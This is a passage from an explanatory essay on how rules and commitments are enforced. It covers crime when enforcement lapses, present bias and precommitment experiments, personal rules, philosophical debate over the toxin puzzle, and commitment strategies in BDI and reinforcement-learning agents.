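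The theories predict different results when enforcement disappears. Crime should rise quickly if fear of punishment keeps order, but most people should behave as before if they have internalised the norms. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and for the rest of the occupation only an improvised, unarmed watch corps took their place. The legal scholar Johannes Andenaes later reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, did not increase noticeably.

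This supports Hobbes about robbers. Swindlers could still expect to lose their jobs or reputations, or to face a court after the war, so their restraint does not prove that they had internalised any norms. But a hundred robberies a month in a large city means that almost no one committed robbery, even with the police gone.

Another approach is to compare people from different societies under the same rules. For years, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid between 1997 and 2002, while those from Norway and Sweden left none. Durkheim or McCloskey would expect such a difference among people who had no punishment from the city to fear. Late in 2002 the city gained the power to take away their diplomatic number plates,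 and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. Norms from home seem to explain much of the difference between diplomats when violations went unpunished, but a credible penalty changed the behaviour of nearly all of them.

The parking-fine evidence cannot distinguish Basu's theory from ordinary deterrence, because the penalty and people's expectations changed together. An experiment could tell randomly chosen drivers how often the police actually stop people for speeding. If those who had underestimated the risk slowed down, that would show that expectations matter even when the law and policing stay the same. Testing whether such information could also change what officials expect of one another would be harder, because it would mean informing whole police forces and courts.

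Reforms that take privileges away from only some elites would be the best test of North, Wallis and Weingast's theory. It predicts violence when the losers command troops, and much less when the losers are equally rich but command none.

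## How can a single agent enforce a rule on itself over time?

When a person resolves to save money or go to bed early, no police officer or trading partner enforces the rule. The same person makes the rule, gains from breaking it and decides what happens if it is broken. Such a rule needs enforcement only if the person will later want to break it, and economists can explain why people come to want this even when nothing unexpected happens.

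### Plans that change when the moment comes

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) showed that people who choose the best plan today generally won't want to follow it later, even if their circumstances turn out exactly as they expected. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 6 now or 10 in the next period, and gives every later reward half the weight of an immediate one. It values the 6 at 6 and the 10 at 5, so it takes the 6. One period earlier, it valued them at 3 and 5 because both were in the future, so it planned to wait. This extra weight on immediate rewards is called present bias.

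Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. An agent that halves the value of a reward for *each* period of delay also takes the 6, since it compares 6 with 5. But it already preferred the 6 one period earlier, when it compared 3 with 2.5, so it never planned to wait. This agent discounts at a constant rate, and Strotz proved that only such discounting guarantees that an agent will follow its earlier plans.

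The usual formula for present bias gives a stream of rewards the value

*u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …),

where *δ* is ordinary discounting and *β*, which is below 1, applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. In the example, *β* is 1/2 and *δ* is 1.

Strotz described two ways to deal with the conflict. Under consistent planning, an agent considers only plans that it will carry out. The agent in the example knows it will take the 6, so it would accept a guaranteed 7 in place of the choice, although it would rather wait for the 10. Under precommitment, the agent removes or penalises the option it would otherwise take later. Removing the 6 in advance raises the value of the future from 3 to 5, so the agent would give up as much as 2 to do this. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. He thought uncertainty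 about future needs kept people from precommitting more often, because they wanted to keep their options open.

An agent using a precommitment device arranges prevention or sanctions against itself. A personal rule leaves every option open and every direct payoff unchanged, so it must work through what the agent expects itself to do later.

### How well precommitment devices work

In 1972 the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green showed that even pigeons will precommit. They let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options. After a wait of *T* seconds, one option led to the original choice and the other led to only the larger reward. When *T* was short, the pigeons kept the choice open and then took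 the smaller reward. When *T* was long, they chose the option that ruled out the smaller reward.

A pigeon can bind itself without understanding temptation. It only has to learn that one option leads to a small reward and the other to a larger, slightly later one, and to prefer the larger reward when both are far enough away. A learning agent could acquire the same habit by trial and error.

Penalizing an option was less reliable than removing it. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could commit themselves to the larger reward and still take the smaller one, but would be punished for it. They occasionally did so, and got both the smaller reward and the punishment.

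Two trials in the Philippines show a similar contrast among people. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 bank clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings goal the client chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group.

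In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) tested a contract under which low-income savers promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for default. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the savers defaulted.

People can choose such harmful contracts if they underestimate their present bias. In the example, a penalty must exceed 1 to stop the agent from taking the 6. An agent that expects to value the 10 at 5.6 may think a penalty of 0.5 is enough. But when it has to choose, it values the 10 at only 5, so it takes the 6 and loses 0.5 to the penalty. It ends up with 5.5 instead of the 6 it would have had without the contract.

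The evidence on deadlines is well known, but it is weaker than its reputation. In an experiment Ariely and Wertenbroch reported in 2002, people had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another set its own, and a third had only the final deadline. Many people who could choose set themselves early deadlines that they would be fined for missing. These helped somewhat, but the group with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

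*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the experiment with 124 participants and doubled the payments and penalties. About 93% of those who could set deadlines chose binding ones for the first two texts, on average 11.6 and 7.8 days before the final deadline. But the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. A nearly identical run with 120 participants a year earlier gave virtually the same results.

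The replication was not exact, because the original researchers no longer had the instructions and the new version ran on computers. Many participants also dropped out. Even with evenly spaced deadlines, participants submitted only 52% of the texts, whereas the original paper implied that everyone had finished. However, Hyndman and Bisin also found that many participants in the original study should have lost money under its stated payment rule, though Ariely recalled that the problem never came up.

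Deadlines can even make people less likely to finish a task. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) paid students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. A deadline gives people a reason to start, but it can also keep them from doing the work at a better time. People clearly want to bind themselves, but the devices they choose will not necessarily help them.

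### A lapse as a precedent

The psychologist George Ainslie argued that people can also control themselves without any device, by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone who thinks "if I stay up late tonight, I'll stay up late every night" compares a series of early nights with a series of late ones, and the early nights may look better even when a single late night is tempting.

Suppose the agent in the example faces its choice twice, now and later. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to it now.

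| | It waits later | It lapses later |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits now** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| **It lapses now** | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Waiting both times is better than lapsing both times, but lapsing now and waiting later is better still. So the agent will keep the rule only if it believes that lapsing now will lead it to lapse later. Subtracting 8 from every number gives the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie described a person's successive selves as players in a repeated version of that game. A cheated trader can take something back from the cheater, but a later self can only do something that the earlier self, looking ahead, would dislike.

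*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether linking choices in this way changes them. For each participant, they found two sums of money such that the person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger sum in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that the same choice would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that they could choose freely each time.

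Knowing this, 33% switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best predictor of later ones, 46% switched, though the sample was too small for the difference from 33% to be significant. When participants had to bind themselves to one choice for all five occasions, 84% switched.

The experiment does not show why one lapse should lead to more. In a series of only two choices, it shouldn't, for the same reason cooperation breaks down when two agents know which round is the last. An agent is justified in believing that one lapse will lead to more only if the series has no known end or the agent is unsure what kind of agent it is.

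### A lapse as evidence of weak will

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people don't know how much willpower they have. They find out during a craving but cannot accurately recall the feeling afterwards, so they have to judge their willpower by what they did.

A two-period example shows how this can sustain a rule. In each period, an agent can indulge at once, which is worth 2, or start a diet. Finishing the diet is worth 12, minus 4 for the discomfort of a craving along the way, and giving up halfway is worth 4. During the craving, the discomfort feels like 5 to an agent with a strong will and 9 to one with a weak will. Before counting discomfort, finishing is worth 8 more than giving up, so the strong-willed agent finishes, while the weak-willed agent gives up if nothing else is at stake.

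But a weak agent that remembers giving up will know in the next period that its will is weak and expect to fail again, which makes the diet worth only 4. If immediate indulgence, worth 2, is tempting enough to feel like 5, the agent won't start the diet. Seen from the first period, not starting loses 2, the difference between half a diet and none. Holding out during the first craving lowers the weak agent's payoff by only 1, so it holds out if it has at least an even chance of remembering a lapse. It must also begin with at least 25% confidence that its will is strong, or it would not think the diet worth trying.

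In this model a personal rule depends on memory. Someone who easily forgets lapses or explains them away has less reason to fear the next one, so written records and clear limits help. The fear of looking weak can also make a rule too rigid. People may refuse even sensible exceptions if they cannot later verify that the exceptions were justified, which is how Bénabou and Tirole explain miserliness and overwork. They cite an experiment in which about a quarter of participants in effect precommitted against their own thrift by choosing a luxury prize, such as a massage, over cash of equal or greater value. Those participants said they feared they would otherwise spend the money on things like rent.

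### Can a later self forgive the lapse?

After a lapse, an agent can decide that the lapse was an exception and return to the rule. If the agent expects to do this, it can lapse now and wait later, which is the combination worth 11, so the rule no longer restrains it. Two traders face a similar problem when both would gain by calling off a punishment, but an agent renegotiating with itself has no other party who could refuse.

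Bénabou and Tirole chose their approach partly to avoid this problem. In their model, a lapse changes what the agent knows about itself, and forgiving the lapse doesn't undo that change. The agent could undo it only by forgetting the lapse or finding an excuse for it.

*Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) treats a personal rule as a subgame perfect equilibrium among successive selves who know their own preferences exactly, so a lapse reveals nothing new about the agent. A lapse matters only because the agent's plan calls for different behaviour afterwards, and each self has reason to follow the plan if it expects later selves to do so.

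Suppose that after each choice between 6 and 10, another follows with probability *d*. Under a plan like grim trigger, a single lapse ends the rule for good. Each later lapse is worth 3 to the present self instead of 5, a loss of 2, so waiting is worthwhile if 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 1/3. But the objection about forgiveness applies to this threat, because every later self would rather return to the rule after one more lapse.

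In their 2013 working paper of the same title, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the harshest credible punishment in their model is short. After a lapse, the person binges for one more period and then returns to roughly the best plan available. In the example, the punishment is to lapse on the next occasion too, then resume waiting. This lowers the present self's payoff by 2*d* and deters a lapse if *d* ≥ 1/2.

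The self that carries out the punishment does not want to forgive, because punishing lets it take the 6 while its successors go back to waiting, which is the plan it most prefers. The earlier self loses, because it wanted its successor to wait.

An agent might still announce every day that the rule starts tomorrow. In the *Supplement to "Poverty and Self-Control"* (2015), Bernheim and colleagues discuss Ainslie's answer, which is that people can revise a personal rule for later occasions but not for the present one. A man who has resolved to shine his shoes before breakfast can change the rule, but not just before he is due to shine them. If he changes it then, he may feel that he has broken it and so trust his other resolutions less.

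But this restriction is itself a personal rule and needs the same support as any other. The theory also allows too many equilibria, as the folk theorem does. An agent that expects to lapse every time has no reason to wait even once, so that expectation is self-enforcing too. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people arrive at workable rules by trial and error or by copying others.

### Poverty and outside control

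Bernheim and colleagues apply their theory to saving. In each period, a person with present bias decides how much to spend, and the rest earns a fixed rate of interest. The person can borrow only up to a limit. They restrain their spending because they expect one splurge to lead to another.

Someone close to their credit limit has little left to squander, so their next splurge would be small, and the prospect of it does little to deter them from splurging now. In the earlier example, suppose the present self would lose only 0.8, instead of 2, from a lapse on the next occasion. The prospect of that single lapse could then never deter the present self from lapsing now for a gain of 1, even if another choice were certain to follow.

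The full argument is harder because punishments do not always get worse as wealth grows, but Bernheim and colleagues prove that if people with a given degree of present bias can save at some levels of wealth but not at others, there are two thresholds. No personal rule can stop people below the lower threshold from running down everything they have, while some rule lets people above the higher one keep accumulating wealth without limit. People with very strong present bias cannot save at any level of wealth, and those with very weak bias can save at every level. The theorem shows that poverty can undermine self-control even when the poor and the rich have the same preferences, but it does not show how often this happens.

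The theory also predicts that outside help can weaken a personal rule. A locked account protects money from the next splurge, so its owner has less to fear from breaking the rule. People with few assets may gain from the lock because their own rules would fail anyway, while richer people may save more without it. Bernheim and colleagues therefore favour accounts that lock savings until the owner reaches a chosen target and then release everything, much like the goal-based accounts in the Philippines.

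Bénabou and Tirole give a similar warning, with a different argument. A child whose parents enforce every good habit gets no evidence of having a strong will, so may be less willing to attempt anything difficult as an adult.

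## Is it rational to keep a commitment when breaking it would pay?

Present bias makes an agent break its plans because its preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. But an agent whose preferences never change can have trouble with commitments too. It may gain by making a promise or a threat and later see that carrying it out would bring only a loss. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would go through with it. If the agent would not, and knows this, it may be unable to make the commitment sincerely.

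### The toxin puzzle

The usual test case is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), in which a billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner detects whether the person has the intention, and if they do, the money will be in their account by morning. They don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and may change their mind after receiving it.

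Suppose the person values the million at 100 and the illness at −10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, while going without the money is worth 0. But by the afternoon the money is either already in the account or not, so drinking only subtracts 10. The person can foresee this at midnight. Planning to collect the money and then back out doesn't work, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

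A precommitment device would solve the problem. The person could agree to give all their money to their least favourite political party if they failed to drink. Kavka's billionaire forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis. A personal rule against breaking promises to oneself might be enough, but Kavka assumes that the person has no such rule.

### If only future consequences count

On the orthodox view, an agent should always choose the act with the best consequences from that moment on. The person should therefore not drink and, knowing this, cannot intend to. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command that people can give themselves at will. The million is a reason to have the intention, but the person has no reason to drink. Kavka thinks that reasons for action limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what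 they can believe.

An agent that has threatened to punish faces the same difficulty if punishing would hurt it too. In 1978 Kavka described a nation that can deter a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But the nation knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. For a purely self-interested agent, the obstacle would be the harm to itself. On the orthodox view, such an agent can rationally make a sincere threat only if punishing would bring some later gain, such as a reputation. Subgame perfection requires the same.

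Critics object that agents who follow this view do worse by their own standard, since they never get the million. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was no reason to reject it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children one after another. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his own manuscripts. It was rational to take the drug, even though burning the manuscripts was irrational. Likewise, a person offered the million should become someone who would drink the toxin, if they can, but drinking it would still be irrational.

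Kavka's claim about what people can intend is also disputed. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* cites several philosophers who argue that people can form an intention because having it would benefit them, and that doing so is sometimes rational. If these philosophers are right, the person might get the million after all, but it would still be unclear whether the person should then drink the toxin.

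### Trustworthiness that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier thought the orthodox view was wrong about the act as well as the intention. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that rational agents should be constrained maximisers. In Stephen Darwall's summary, such an agent keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and otherwise maximises its own utility. MacIntosh notes in *Two Gauthiers?* that the agent restrains itself only towards others with the same disposition, so it does not let known cheats exploit it.

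Being trustworthy benefits an agent only if others can recognise it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Suppose that the partner cooperates only with agents it believes to be trustworthy, and that it always recognises an honest agent. An honest agent then gets 2. A pretender gets 1 if the partner detects the pretence, which happens with probability *t*, and otherwise gets 3 by cheating. The pretender's average is 3 − 2*t*, so an honest agent does better only if *t* is above 1/2. Gauthier thought that people are translucent enough to meet this kind of condition, and programs that can read one another's code might meet it more fully. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive one another, although his argument depends on it.

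In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) develops the theory with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other harvest. The first farmer's crops are ready a week before the second's, and after the harvest he will retire to Florida, where his reputation at home won't matter. The second farmer is good at recognising insincerity. If the first farmer believes he will have sufficient reason not to return the help, he cannot sincerely promise to return it, and both will harvest alone.

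Gauthier concludes that the first farmer has misunderstood his reasons. A way of deliberating should be judged by all its effects, including the promises it makes possible. He proposes that an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. A buyer who promises $100 for an object worth that much to him should pay, even if he later realises the seller would have accepted $50. But someone who promises to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for a crucial interview, may break the promise.

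By this test the person should drink the toxin, because 90 is better than 0. Gauthier adds that it would make sense to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to get the million. Deciding to drink gets the same result without the uncomfortable night. A defender of the orthodox view can agree that the straps would make sense in that case and still deny that someone free to refuse should drink.

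### When a threat has failed

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one announces that she will stop contributing. The other needs the lane and would maintain it alone if he had to, but he threatens to let it decay unless she continues. Suppose the lane is worth 8 to him, and upkeep costs him 6 alone, or 3 if they share it. He gets 5 if she gives in. If she ignores the threat, he gets 0 by carrying it out and 2 by maintaining the lane himself.

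| | Makes no commitment | Commits and keeps to it | Commits and backs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxin** | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| **Threat that has failed** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Keeping the commitment is worse than backing out in both cases. But the person who drinks is still better off than if they had never formed the intention, while the neighbour who lets the lane decay is worse off than if he had never made the threat. So he should not carry out the threat and, knowing this, cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier had earlier argued that nuclear deterrence was rational, but he withdrew that argument in this paper.

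The test also rules out some useful promises. In another version of the harvest, the first farmer gets 5 if the two don't cooperate. If they do, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. Promising to return the help looks worthwhile, but he would break the promise if he were unlucky. The second farmer gets 9 without cooperation, 10 if the first returns the help and 0 if he doesn't. Helping would get her only 8 on average, so she refuses.

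Gauthier's solution is to judge a general policy instead of a single promise or threat. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Even if retaliating loses money on one occasion, the firm may still be better off than it would have been without the policy. If the neighbour had ten such disputes and his threats worked in nine, he would gain 3 each time, or 27 in total. He would lose only 2 by carrying out the tenth threat, so he should do it. But no policy can justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would lose more than the whole policy gains.

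A promise to punish is easier to justify if the agent makes it to other potential victims. Suppose two merchants promise each other to boycott anyone who cheats either of them. If the first has already joined a costly boycott for the second, the second has already benefited, like the farmer whose harvest is in. By Gauthier's test, he should join the next boycott if the agreement as a whole has left him better off.

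### Dispositions that stop paying

Parfit argues that having a disposition can be in an agent's interest even when acting on it is irrational. In his example, two people are stranded on an island and can see each other's intentions. The first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. On Parfit's view, it would be irrational for the second to ignore this threat, because both would die.

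Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had once saved the second man's life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view it would still be rational for him to die rather than give up a coconut. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting, but then the farmer whose crops have already been harvested could stop being trustworthy just long enough to break his promise.

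Judging whole policies does not seem to avoid the problem. If a man would have died years ago without a policy, he is better off for having adopted it, even if following it now will kill him.

Gauthier defends his theory by arguing that acts have no standard of success comparable to truth for beliefs. A belief is true or false however a person arrived at it, whereas he thinks an act is rational if a good way of deliberating would select it. Parfit points out that a useful belief about rationality can still be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie could act rationally, the belief would benefit them but still be false. This defeats any argument that Gauthier's theory is true merely because believing it is beneficial, but it does not prove that agents must judge each act separately, which Gauthier denies.

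### Agreement between earlier and later selves

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, Edward McClennen (1993) reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about plans. He argues that standard theory treats a rule as a mere maxim, to follow only when it recommends the best act anyway, and that people who think this way have to settle for second-best results. His alternative is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even if a different act would look better at the time.

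The later self needs a reason to obey the earlier one. As Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to obey when resolute choice gives the best result for the agent's successive selves. In the toxin puzzle, a later self who gets the money and the illness ends up with 90, and one who never got the money ends up with 0. McClennen therefore agrees with Gauthier that the person should drink. But the self deciding in the afternoon already has the money and can keep it without drinking. McClennen can reply that an agent willing to reason this way would not have received the money, but that brings back the dispute over whether the value of a disposition carries over to the act.

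The argument gives less support for carrying out a threat that has failed. If the neighbour lets the lane decay, the agent's later self would be worse off for carrying out the threat and would have gained nothing from making it. He would have an incentive to carry it out only if it were part of a longer plan that had benefited him, much as in Gauthier's account of policies.

### When to reopen a decision

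The philosopher Michael Bratman gives intentions a more modest role. People make partial plans in advance and fill in the details later. Bratman notes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) that this helps them organise their own activities and coordinate with others. Plans could not do this if people kept reconsidering them. His theory became a basis for designing software agents.

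In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that a rational agent's intentions resist reconsideration, often through habit and without deliberation. Someone who has planned a journey need not compare all the routes again at every junction. But Bratman tries to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. So a habit of not reconsidering decisions can be rational without making it rational to carry out every intention.

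Bratman judges whether an agent should stick to a plan after reconsidering it by asking how the agent will later feel about the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet the highest settings are so painful that he would rather have stayed at 0. On Bratman's view, he should choose a stopping point and keep to it, because he would regret repeatedly revising his plan.

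The test gives a different result in the toxin puzzle, because nobody who refused to drink after getting the million would regret it. The person should therefore refuse, and if they foresee this, they cannot form the intention to drink. By the same test, an agent should carry out a costly punishment if it would later regret letting the violation pass, perhaps because others then started cheating. The test would not require the agent to punish if the loss would bring nothing in return.

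Gauthier's complaint about the orthodox view applies here too, since Bratman's planner goes without the million. Bratman can answer that an agent can choose only among the options still open to it, and by the afternoon, drinking the toxin cannot affect whether it gets the money. Other critics doubt that plans matter so much even in cases of temptation. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the self-torturer only has to stop at some acceptable point, whether or not he planned to stop there. Bratman later moved away from the idea that resolve means acting against one's present preferences, and suggested that an agent may instead be under rational pressure to change them.

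### Choosing against one's own welfare

All these arguments start from what serves the agent's own aims. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) questions whether people's choices always serve their own aims. He distinguishes narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is torture. If knowing about torture sickens someone, they feel sympathy, and stopping it would make them feel better. If they feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, they show commitment. Sen's kind of commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

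This gives the farmer a reason to return the help that has nothing to do with his own gain. It also gives an agent a reason to punish a violation it thinks was wrong, even at a loss. In the toxin puzzle it gives most people no reason to drink, because the billionaire expressly allows them to change their minds and nobody else depends on their drinking. But someone who thinks it wrong to abandon a resolution could sincerely intend to drink, and so get the money.

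An economist might object that a person who keeps a costly promise simply prefers keeping it, so the choice still maximises their utility. Sen replies, in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that this uses one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, actual choices and view of what should be done. He says a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Peacock adds in *Conclusion* that Sen thought cooperators could satisfy their true preferences better by following a moral rule than by acting on those preferences. But either player in a prisoner's dilemma would still gain by defecting, so Sen's account shows how commitment can help people but doesn't prove that self-interest requires it.

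### What remains disputed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop, but there is no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it.

Parfit and Gauthier agree that an agent should acquire a disposition to keep its commitments if the disposition would make its life go better. They disagree about whether the agent then acts rationally when it keeps a commitment that it would do better to break, and comparing how well different agents do cannot settle this disagreement.

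A more practical question is whether an agent can acquire such a disposition while believing it would be irrational to act on it. Gauthier claimed, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that nobody who thought retaliation irrational could intend to retaliate. Parfit replied that this cannot be true of dispositions in general, since the man with the robber in his house could acquire one by taking a drug. But he allowed that people might often find it easier to commit themselves if they believed that keeping the commitment would be rational.

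## How has commitment been built into artificial agents?

A person may be unable to acquire a disposition if they think acting on it would be irrational. Programmers don't face this obstacle, because they can write the exact conditions for abandoning a plan into an agent's code. Developers of language models have less control, since they can train a model to follow a rule but then have to test whether the training worked.

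### When a program may drop an intention

Many software agents, called BDI agents, follow Bratman's theory of planning and keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the beliefs describe the building, the desires are all the deliveries it would like to make, and the intentions are the deliveries it has settled on.

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment in formal logic. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something it believes is not yet the case and will keep that goal until it believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment fanatical, so they added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal when it believes its reason for the goal no longer holds, as when a customer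 cancels an order.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three strategies:

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps looking for an office that no longer exists |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | gives up if the office has closed |
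| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | also gives up if the customer cancels |

An agent following any of these strategies does not check whether carrying out its intention still benefits it. A blind or single-minded agent that somehow formed the intention to drink Kavka's toxin would therefore drink it the next day and get the million. An open-minded agent that cared only about the money would no longer have a goal that drinking could serve once the money had arrived.

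Sticking to a plan also saves an agent the time it would spend replanning. David Kinny and Georgeff measured this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid where holes appeared and an agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a "cautious" one made a new plan after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent.

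Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time replanning only to get the same plan. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Planning time also matters. Suppose a hole is eight steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 8 = 10 units of time, while the cautious one plans before every step and arrives after 8 × (2 + 1) = 24. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would arrive just as soon and would never chase a hole that had vanished.

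Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target disappeared, and it did better than one that followed every plan to the end. This policy is close to single-minded commitment. But no other agent in the grid relied on the agent's plans, so the experiment could measure only how much thinking time commitment saves, not what an agent gains when others can count on it.

### Learning to precommit

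A programmer decides how firmly these agents commit. Glukhov doubts that an agent could come to commit itself by maximising reward, because commitment means deliberately accepting a less than optimal result. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish offer a partial counterexample in *A Reinforcement Learning Model of Precommitment in Decision Making* (2010), which models choices like those of Rachlin and Green's pigeons.

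A standard learning agent discounts future rewards exponentially, meaning at a constant rate. Strotz showed that such an agent follows its earlier plans, so it does not need precommitment.

Precommitment becomes useful under hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. In the earlier choice between 6 now and 10 one step later, the 10 is worth 5 when the agent chooses, so it takes the 6. One step earlier, the 6 was worth 3 and the 10 was worth 3.3, so the agent would have done better to remove the option of taking the 6.

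Most learning algorithms with hyperbolic discounting still fail to discover this, because they calculate the value of each situation from the value of the next one. At the moment of choice, having both options is worth 6 and having only the larger one is worth 5. One step earlier, the algorithm halves both numbers and gets 3 and 2.5, so it keeps the choice open.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish solved the problem by building the agent out of many small learners, each of which discounts exponentially at its own rate. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to a reward *d* steps away is 1/(1 + *d*). Each learner calculates the value of the earlier options, given what the agent as a whole will do later. The agent then compares the learners' average values for each option. The average is 3 for keeping the choice and 3.3 for giving it up, so the agent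 precommits.

A reward learner can therefore learn to bind itself without a concept of temptation. This answers Glukhov only in part, because someone had to give the agent an unusual way of discounting and an option that removes the smaller reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that precommitment depends heavily on the exact shape of the discount curve. They wanted to explain impulsive behaviour in animals and people. An engineer who only wants a program to stick to its plans can use exponential discounting instead.

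### Norms that an agent makes its own

Other designers have tried to make agents follow norms without removing any of their options. The simplest way is to set a fixed order of priority. Yan and colleagues describe an architecture called BOID, which uses such an order to resolve conflicts between an agent's obligations and its desires and intentions. An agent is selfish if it puts desires first and socially responsible if it puts obligations first. Other designs make norms less absolute. In Nu-BDI, the agent marks the steps in each plan that a norm affects, ranks the plans and picks the one that violates the norms least.

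Rosaria Conte and Giulia Andrighetto, who studied norms with computer simulations, wanted agents to acquire this priority through experience. Their group's EMIL-A architecture infers from other agents' behaviour and messages that a norm exists, then tracks its salience, or how prominent the norm seems in the group. Salience rises when the agent sees others comply or punish violators and falls when violations go unpunished. In a later version, once a norm is salient enough, the agent complies without comparing costs and benefits. If salience drops again, the agent resumes comparing them.

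The condition that *p* × *s* must exceed *g* matters while such an agent is learning the norm, but much less afterwards. In *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (2015), Daniel Villatoro, Andrighetto, Conte and Jordi Sabater-Mir simulated a market for web services and compared these agents with ones that only calculated their own gain. The agents that could internalise norms cooperated more and adapted better when conditions changed unpredictably. But salience reflects which norms the group enforces, useful or not, so these agents would presumably internalise a pointless norm just as readily.

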